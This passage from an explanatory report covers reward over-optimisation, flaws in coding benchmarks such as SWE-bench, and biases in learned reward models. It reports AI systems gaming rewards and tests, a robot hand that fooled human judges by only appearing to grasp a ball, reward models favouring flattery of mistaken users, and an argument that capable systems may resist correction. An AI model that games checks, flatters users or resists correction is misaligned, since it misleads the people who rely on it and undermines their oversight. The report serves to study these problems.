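The highest gold score rose roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but they are much less able to distinguish √(log *M*) from log *M*, and the two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise to the gold model's choices, changing about a third of them,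 the fits became somewhat looser. They tested best-of-*n* and a calculation that imitates reinforcement learning by reweighting answers, but they did not train a policy or use human judges.

### Stopping early and staying close

If quality rises and then falls during the search, the search should stop near the peak. The score may not show where the peak is, because it can keep rising after quality starts to fall. Finding the peak requires a second measure of quality that the search is not trying to raise. For example, a company could ask people to judge a sample of answers at intervals, and stop when their ratings get worse.

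This should work if the decline is gradual and the judges can see it. It would have failed with Wen's judges, who approved more answers after training although the share of correct answers barely rose. It also gives little warning if quality collapses suddenly, as Skalse and colleagues say happened in earlier experiments with both learned and hand-written rewards. Stopping at the best average also doesn't protect every answer. In the example with rare bonuses, a search through 100 candidates does nearly as well on average as a search of any other size, but about one search in ten still ends on a candidate that won because of a fault.

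Aouad and colleagues offer a way to choose the stopping point from the amount of data. In their model, two things limit the gain in quality. One is how far the policy may move. The other is that comparisons teach the machine only about the answers that appear in them. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and only a fraction *p* of these are relevant to a new question, so the machine can do little better than pick the best of about 2*pM* answers. The two limits together give

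gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where σ is the spread of quality and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Their advice is to let *K* grow in step with log(*pM*), because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

This advice is useful as a guide to proportions, but nobody knows *p* for a real system. Taken literally, with 100,000 comparisons, it gives an allowance of 6.9 if *p* is 1%, which corresponds to choosing from about 2,700 candidates. If *p* is 0.01%, the allowance is 2.3, which corresponds to choosing from about 26.

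The second standard reply is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model has learned from ordinary human writing, and the reward model has learned from similar answers, so staying close should keep the search where the scores are fairly reliable.

When Gao and his co-authors varied the penalty, a stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not change its gold score at a given distance from where it started. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which also requires knowing where to stop. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

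With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty can fail altogether, because a policy can greatly raise its average score by changing very few answers. Suppose the starting model exploits a certain fault once in a million answers and gets 1,000 extra points each time. A policy that exploits it in 1% of its answers gains 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence from generating two answers and keeping the better one. If the starting model exploits the fault a thousand times less often but gets a million points each time, a policy that exploits it once in 100,000 answers gains the same 10 points with about a thousandth of the divergence.

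Kwa and colleagues proved that when the score is heavy-tailed, there are always policies like this with an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all the answers stay the same, so the high average doesn't reflect an improvement in quality. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence. In the reward models they tested, they did not find a way to get a large gain in score with a small divergence. Using the best string their program found in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the score by about 0.03 points.

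Limiting the score would remove the enormous bonuses, but it causes trouble when the true stakes are also enormous. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a machine that trades shares. If its reward has upper and lower limits, it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

The penalty also can't correct a rule that leaves something out. In the ten-paragraph article, it would slow the shift from explanation to evidence, but the best stopping point would still depend on a value that the rule doesn't contain. New human judgments could supply that value, which is the reason for training a new reward model at intervals during the search. Under simplified assumptions, Gao and his co-authors calculated that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of new models, so going from one to ten helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Each new model also needs another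 round of human judging.

### A limit on all general-purpose AI?

Limiting the search is an old idea for dealing with faulty objectives, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss it. One proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the high-scoring candidates instead of taking the top one. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further and argue that general-purpose AI systems as a whole need a "principled limit" on optimisation.

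Maier and colleagues begin with two kinds of error. Training never reaches the exact optimum of its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and the objective never fully captures what the developer wants. They then draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the gap between the objective and the true goal. If the gap has a lighter tail than the true goal, meaning that extreme values are rarer, more optimisation remains useful. As the gap's tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. They consider the harmful case a "plausible default" for a general-purpose system, because its rule leaves so much out. Nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation becomes harmful, and they expect a capable system past that point to resist correction, so they conclude that developers must stop before reaching it.

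The first two claims are sound, and the evidence in the earlier sections supports the second. The step to a harmful default is much weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and a long list of omissions doesn't determine how heavy the tail of the gap is. The sum of many small, independent errors tends to follow a bell curve, which has a light tail. Omissions are unlikely to be independent, so this doesn't prove safety, but the claim that harm is the default still needs evidence. The little evidence available, from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, weakly suggests light tails. The final step, that systems will resist correction, also depends on an assumption about the goals of capable machines. Maier and colleagues note that some researchers dispute this assumption.

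Their conclusion also has a practical gap. They suggest stopping training early with a safety margin, or limiting the size of the model, but they give no rule for choosing the margin. It would have to be measured from the breaking point, and they argue that nobody knows where that is.

The experiments with gold models suggest that the amount of optimisation that is too much depends on the rule. The gold model's score peaked later with larger reward models and higher with more data. A developer can therefore search further after improving the rule, but should expect to pass the peak sooner if they only add computing power to the search. To know when to stop, the developer still needs a measure of quality that the search has not been trying to raise.

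## Do passing tests show that code is good?

Code is one of the best cases for a written scoring rule, because unit tests can check a program by running it. Test results can also be compared with human judgment, because in most shared software projects somebody reads each proposed change before accepting it.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench is a widely used set of programming problems for AI systems. It dates from 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with a real *issue*, which is a bug report or feature request. A programmer resolved the issue with a *patch* (a set of changes to the code) and added tests for it. The project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code, then *merged* (accepted) the patch.

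An AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the patch is graded. A program runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch must pass every test to count as a solution, and nobody reads the patches that pass.

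Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. There were 93 reviewers, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research institute that also runs the benchmark. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history so that a system can't look up the human fix.

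### What maintainers thought of the patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. The maintainers came from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 had written the patches. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether good patches were failing the tests. The main comparison covered 95 of the 500 problems.

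The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, as they do in real reviews. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it, which matters because many programmers trust AI code less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed programmers about changes that had already passed a project's automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an unexplained change from an AI than from a human, and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers may still have recognised AI code by its style.

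The reviewers also looked at 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged the patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections were probably about finishing touches. Some objections may have been correct, since merged code can have faults and a project's standards can rise. But a scoring rule that agreed perfectly with the original reviewers would still have disagreed with these reviewers on about a third of these patches.

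METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, but these averages put the share closer to two in five.

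The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It also depends on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty this creates. By a standard calculation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, but the tests clearly passed more patches than the maintainers accepted.

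The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation could come from the projects or from the reviewers.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose from three reasons for asking for changes:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
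- **Code quality:** the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors rather than bad style, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted any patch that maintainers placed more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

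Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found functional faults in more of its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models. A model's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well its code meets a maintainer's other standards.

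METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and the issues were old. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be larger or smaller for later models. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence largely disappeared when it counted only the models that had been the best at their release.

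Some of the study's choices favoured the models. METR removed stray debugging files from the models' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. A smaller, earlier METR review (2025) had counted inadequate tests as one of five faults that make a patch unmergeable.

Figures from real projects look better for AI. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI refactoring changes in its sample. But people often decide which AI changes to submit, and can improve them after review. The merge rate is therefore closer to a measure of a person and an AI working together, while METR measured unassisted first attempts at a fixed list of problems.

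### Wrong patches that pass

Suppose an issue reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A patch stops the crash by treating that date as 28 February. If the test only checks that the program no longer crashes, the patch passes, even though it puts every 29 February appointment on the wrong day. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls this a semantic blind spot, because the test runs the new code but doesn't check whether it handles the date correctly. It distinguishes this from a coverage gap, in which no test runs the affected code.

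The SWE-ABS researchers tried to repair both faults in SWE-bench Verified. They traced which code each human patch affected and generated tests that would run it. They then generated plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, and added tests to catch them. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%.

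In 53 of the 500 problems, the researchers found that some of their new tests depended on behaviour specific to the human patch, so a different but correct patch could have failed them. The researchers revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections, and they classified a sample of 100 rejected patches by hand. The 20% is still an estimate, because it depends on the remaining new tests being fair.

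These errors appeared even though SWE-bench hides its tests from the systems it grades. In older research on automatic program repair, the tools could see the tests, and researchers call a wrong patch that passes under those conditions an overfitting patch, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Training a model on test results applies much more optimisation pressure, and some models then learn to cheat the tests.

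### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for tests that reject good work. One example is a request for the tool pylint to read a certain kind of label in Python code. The programmer who resolved the request wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests load a function by that name, a name that does not appear in the request. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does.

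OpenAI calls such tests narrow, because they require one particular implementation. It calls tests wide if they check things that the problem description doesn't include. For example, one human patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The SWE-bench problem describes only the third, but the tests cover all three, so a system that fixes only the described issue will fail.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The two audits chose and checked problems differently.

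| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Problems audited | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts | An automatic filter flagged them after examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts |
| Who checked them | At least six engineers per problem, with a further team rechecking any fault | Five engineers per problem and, separately, AI agents whose findings a researcher judged |
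| Problems found broken | 82 (59.4% of those audited) | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to the agents and researcher |

The 59.4% covers only the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI reviewed. It chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, the 82 broken ones would make up 16% of the 500, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". For SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' count is 34.1% of all 731 problems and the other count is 27.4%. Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed over, so more problems may be broken.

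METR found far fewer unfair failures. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 issues. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and they came from only three projects. Both findings can also be true, because a model's patch for an unfair problem can be wrong for other reasons.

OpenAI has an interest in finding broken problems, because its own models take these tests and a broken problem excuses a failure. Datacurve had a different interest in finding faults, because it has a competing benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve judged about a third of the SWE-bench Pro verdicts it reviewed to be wrong. This figure counts verdicts rather than problems, so it doesn't directly confirm OpenAI's findings, but it makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the faults.

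An unfair test can also make a pass misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the later version of the software, which is why it passed. A better programmer who hadn't seen that version would have failed.

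### Why the tests miss quality

The people who wrote these tests wanted to confirm that one change worked, not to define good code, and they often knew exactly what the change was. A test could use the name `get_annotation` because the function already existed. It didn't need to check whether the code was readable or in the right file, because a maintainer was going to read the code. As OpenAI points out, the issues and tests came out of long exchanges between collaborators. SWE-bench grades code using only the tests, without those exchanges or a maintainer's review.

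Some of a maintainer's standards also concern future changes to the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and send every warning through it. Some warnings are several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output can't distinguish the two versions. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each long warning will be saved there.

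Maintainers often enforce such standards without stating them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI contributions that maintainers had marked as worthless, most of which they had closed without comment. Anyone turning those decisions into tests would have to guess the reasons for them.

### Adding a reviewer's criteria to the tests

FrontierCode is the most thorough attempt to write these standards down. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers create 150 tasks from projects they look after, with over 40 hours spent on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and lesser criteria such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

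Some of the checks are ordinary tests, and others deal with faults described above. A language model adapts the tests to the names a patch uses, so that the patch isn't rejected over the name of a function. To check that the AI's own tests are useful, a program runs them on the old code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files a patch may change, and a language model judges style. The maintainers also tested their own criteria, first by trying to get a deliberately bad patch to pass, and then by writing an unusual but valid patch to see whether it would pass.

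Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors, but they describe this figure in two ways. One description covers wrong patches that pass, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and the other covers both kinds of error, compared with other leading benchmarks. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and the company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

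The newest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), has harder tasks and more blockers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores suggest that models much newer than those METR tested still fall short of what maintainers want, but they don't measure the same gap METR did, because the tasks are different and the criteria are stricter. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because checking often turned up subtle faults in the merged code. FrontierCode may therefore demand more than maintainers do in practice.

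Other benchmarks have added criteria more cautiously. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes tasks in which an AI writes tests, and checks that those tests fail when the code they are meant to test is disabled. A language model also judges whether the tests are in the right place and follow the project's conventions, but its judgements don't affect the score. For *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent read each project and wrote criteria for scoring patches without running them. The scores tended to rank patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests above those that failed. This is useful where no tests exist, but agreement with the tests can't show that the criteria capture what the tests miss. The researchers also warn that such criteria may rule out valid designs.

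*DoGBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison with maintainers, although it covers changes to documentation rather than code. It compares criteria written by AI agents with lists that maintainers wrote separately. The agents' lists covered 90.9% of the maintainers' criteria, but only 59.8% of the agents' criteria appeared in the maintainers' lists. Some of the extra criteria may have been unnecessary, but experts who read them often agreed with points they hadn't thought of, much as Shankar's participants did. The maintainers also had different priorities, and only one reviewed each item, so another maintainer might have produced a different list.

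Written criteria can catch faults that tests miss, as the `LOG_WARNING` example shows, but it isn't known how much of the gap they close. Researchers could find out by repeating METR's study with patches that FrontierCode has passed and failed. Maintainers who hadn't written the criteria would review these patches, along with human patches for comparison, without knowing the scores. Lu and colleagues report no such test. Even if the criteria did well, they would take a lot of expert work, since 150 tasks at more than 40 hours each come to over 6,000 hours.

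## Can the standard be learned from people's choices?

Picking the better of two answers requires no written criteria and takes far less time than turning a standard into checks, as FrontierCode's maintainers did. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the scoring rule from people's choices. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person chooses, and fit a reward model that predicts those choices. They then search for answers that the model scores highly.

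### Turning choices into scores

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The reward model gives every answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

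The loss for a single comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made.

| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance that people choose the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the person does | Loss if the person chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, and a confident wrong prediction adds the most to that loss. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, a gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, a gap of 3 gives 0.86, and a gap of 1 gives 0.58, which is close to the minimum. The fitted gap therefore reflects how often people chose A.

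The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse of two answers when one is much better. If the answers' scores differ by 10, it predicts that people will choose the lower-scoring one only about once in 22,000 times. Tired judges make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time.

### A backflip that nobody defined

Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. In one task, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare.

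Three processes ran at the same time. The robot practised, using the reward model's scores as its reward. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to the person, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. It also kept refitting the reward model to all the person's choices so far.

After a person had made about 900 choices in less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The clips in 900 pairs last 30 to 60 minutes in total, so the person saw roughly 1% of what the robot did. Christiano and colleagues report a share of under 1% across all the experiments, and their conference abstract gives about 0.1%.

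The team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that includes the robot's height and two smaller terms. It worked, but OpenAI considered the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from people's choices. That opinion covers a single trick and comes from the developers, who also made the 900 choices.

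The tests on standard tasks are better evidence, because Christiano and colleagues could measure success with the tasks' own rewards, which they hid from the system. With 700 human choices per task, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 choices per game. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

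Once fitted, the reward model can score as many candidates as the computer can handle, so a person no longer has to judge each one. People also don't have to explain their standard, because the model can learn it from a consistent pattern in their choices. But the search still maximises a formula, which was fitted to a sample of people's choices about a sample of behaviour.

The sample of comparisons can go out of date during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the real goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies became very long. Having people compare new behaviour throughout training helped to prevent this.

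More comparisons don't help if people misjudge what they see. The robot hand that only appeared to be grasping a ball came from another of these experiments. It had moved between the camera and the ball, and people approved because they couldn't judge depth from the video. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded this behavior too. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

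### ROUGE against a learned reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The posters had also written short summaries, which served as references. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the team released about 65,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted reward models to the labellers' choices and trained language models to write summaries that scored well.

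Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on people's choices to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries within the length limit, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

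The obvious alternative was ROUGE, a word-counting metric that is reasonably good at ranking whole systems. But *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) used human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify which individual summaries people liked. A reward learned from those ratings did significantly better.

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate people. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance. The larger reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs.

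The team then generated up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one that scored highest on each rule. Human ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the search used ROUGE than when it used any of the reward models. This comparison somewhat favours the reward models, because the labellers who judged the results had been trained to apply the same standard as those who supplied the choices. But the reward models also did well on news articles, which were not in their training data. The larger model agreed with labellers on these articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

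The learned reward also became unreliable when policies were optimized too strongly against it. Using an early reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, human ratings first improved and then fell, although the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimized policy wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post. Gao and colleagues later measured this rise and fall in detail.

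### What else a reward model picks up

People's choices show which answer they preferred, but not why. If the more accurate of two answers is usually also the longer one, a network trained on those choices can lower its loss by rewarding accuracy, length or both. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by asking labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model and a second group of people both preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, and the reward model only 63% or 66% (the paper gives both figures).

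Another test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the doubled title higher in 15% of cases, and the larger one in 42%. The larger model did better on most of the other tests, so a reward model can improve overall while developing a fault that is easy to miss.

Later reward models have similar faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models it tested preferred answers with features such as lists 89.5% of the time and wordy answers 60.1% of the time. People often like lists, so a preference for them isn't necessarily an error. Stronger evidence of a fault is that the models disagreed with people more than half the time about vague answers and about answers full of jargon.

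Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the main public ranking. For each model, they started with questions where it gave the correct option its highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the model favored that answer.

| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
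|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (the leader) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column should be zero, because each model had already preferred the correct answer when the user made no suggestion. A policy trained on such scores can score higher by agreeing with people's mistakes, and users of OpenAI's GPT-4o encountered this kind of flattery in 2025.

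Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged ones, although the hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong.

Developers have known about the bias towards length for years, and some have overcorrected for it. Using school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 or 477 words. The old DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, did worse with the long correct answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher.

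Correcting for length is difficult because people sometimes want longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two common corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer. The paper argues that correcting a single bias tends to shift optimisation pressure onto other biases, much as each of the doctor's repairs to the warfarin rule led the search to a different bad answer.

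Fein and colleagues had more success with a correction inside the network. They compared the network's internal numbers for long and short answers, found the direction in which the two groups differed, and removed that component before the network calculated its score. This reduced the biases about length, doubt and the order of the options, with little effect on accuracy elsewhere. It didn't work for agreement with the user. Agreeing is often correct, so the useful signal and the bias overlap, and reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

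### One score for people who disagree

Stiennon's labellers had detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on their work, but two labellers chose the same summary in only about 70% of pairs written by models trained to imitate human-written summaries. For pairs from the model trained with human feedback, they agreed about 60% of the time, though this estimate is rough. The summaries had presumably become harder to tell apart, so each new choice becomes less informative as the model improves.

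Some of the disagreement was error. On one set of pairs, a single labeller agreed with a researcher 78% of the time, while the combined verdict of several labellers agreed 84% of the time. Other disagreements were about what makes a summary good. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. She also describes trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out the bridesmaids. Labellers preferred the first summary by four to three.

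Stiennon and colleagues picked this example from ten contested pairs to show the conflict between coverage and accuracy. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a vote of four to three into a score gap of log(4/3), or about 0.29. The gap would be the same whether all seven labellers were nearly indifferent, or four felt strongly about coverage and three just as strongly about accuracy. A search that simply maximises the score always produces the kind of summary the four preferred, rather than producing both kinds in proportion to the votes.

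The formula also can't represent a cycle like the one the three judges produced earlier with drafts A, B and C, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The loss is lowest when all three drafts get the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair even though each pair had a clear majority.

Stiennon and his co-authors decided themselves what made a good summary and trained the labellers to match their view. They considered this acceptable for summaries but not for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, they recommended having members of the affected groups help define good behaviour and hiring them as labellers.

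### Looking inside a learned reward

A designer can read a hand-written rule and notice that it has no penalty for a crash. A learned rule is harder to check this way because it is a network with millions or billions of parameters, and *RewardBench* (2024) describes the technology as opaque.

The scores are hard to interpret. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes none of the predicted choices, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 3 therefore isn't good or bad in itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human summaries to zero, but the sign of a score then shows only whether an answer scored above or below that average.

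In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to find out what such networks compute. They fitted networks to the true rewards of simple games, which should be easier than fitting them to inconsistent human choices. In one game, an agent moves around a grid and earns a point when it covers a goal square. The researchers mapped which pixels affected the network's score and guessed that the network was instead giving a point whenever no goal square was visible. In training, this matched the true rule, because the goal disappeared only when the agent covered it.

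They confirmed the guess by drawing new situations by hand. When they removed the goal from the grid, the network gave nearly a full point. When they drew two goals and placed the agent on one of them, it gave almost nothing.

Agents trained on the faulty rule still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased the goals, because an agent would earn points by going to that object. The pixel map could show what the network responded to, but not whether this would lead to bad behaviour.

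They found a similar shortcut in the submarine game Seaquest. The network relied mostly on the on-screen score display, which let it detect a point without representing how the game works.

Revealing tests are harder to design for essays than for an 11-by-11 grid. Fein and colleagues found biases in language reward models by changing one feature of an answer at a time, such as its length or how certain it sounded. This is a good way to check for a bias, but only if someone already suspects it.

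### Does a better benchmark score give a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by testing how often it picks the right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,865 questions for this purpose, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". In another set, each question has several correct answers. For a request to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer.

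The best model in their comparison, Skywork-Llama-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following exact instructions. It still ranked first when Fein and colleagues found that it favored agreeing with mistaken users 31% of the time, so a high average doesn't rule out a serious bias.

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict useful results by using 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The models' scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

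Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The team trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained by another method averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the language model's average to roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because their developers had built them from a different base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own base model instead of using the top-ranked one.

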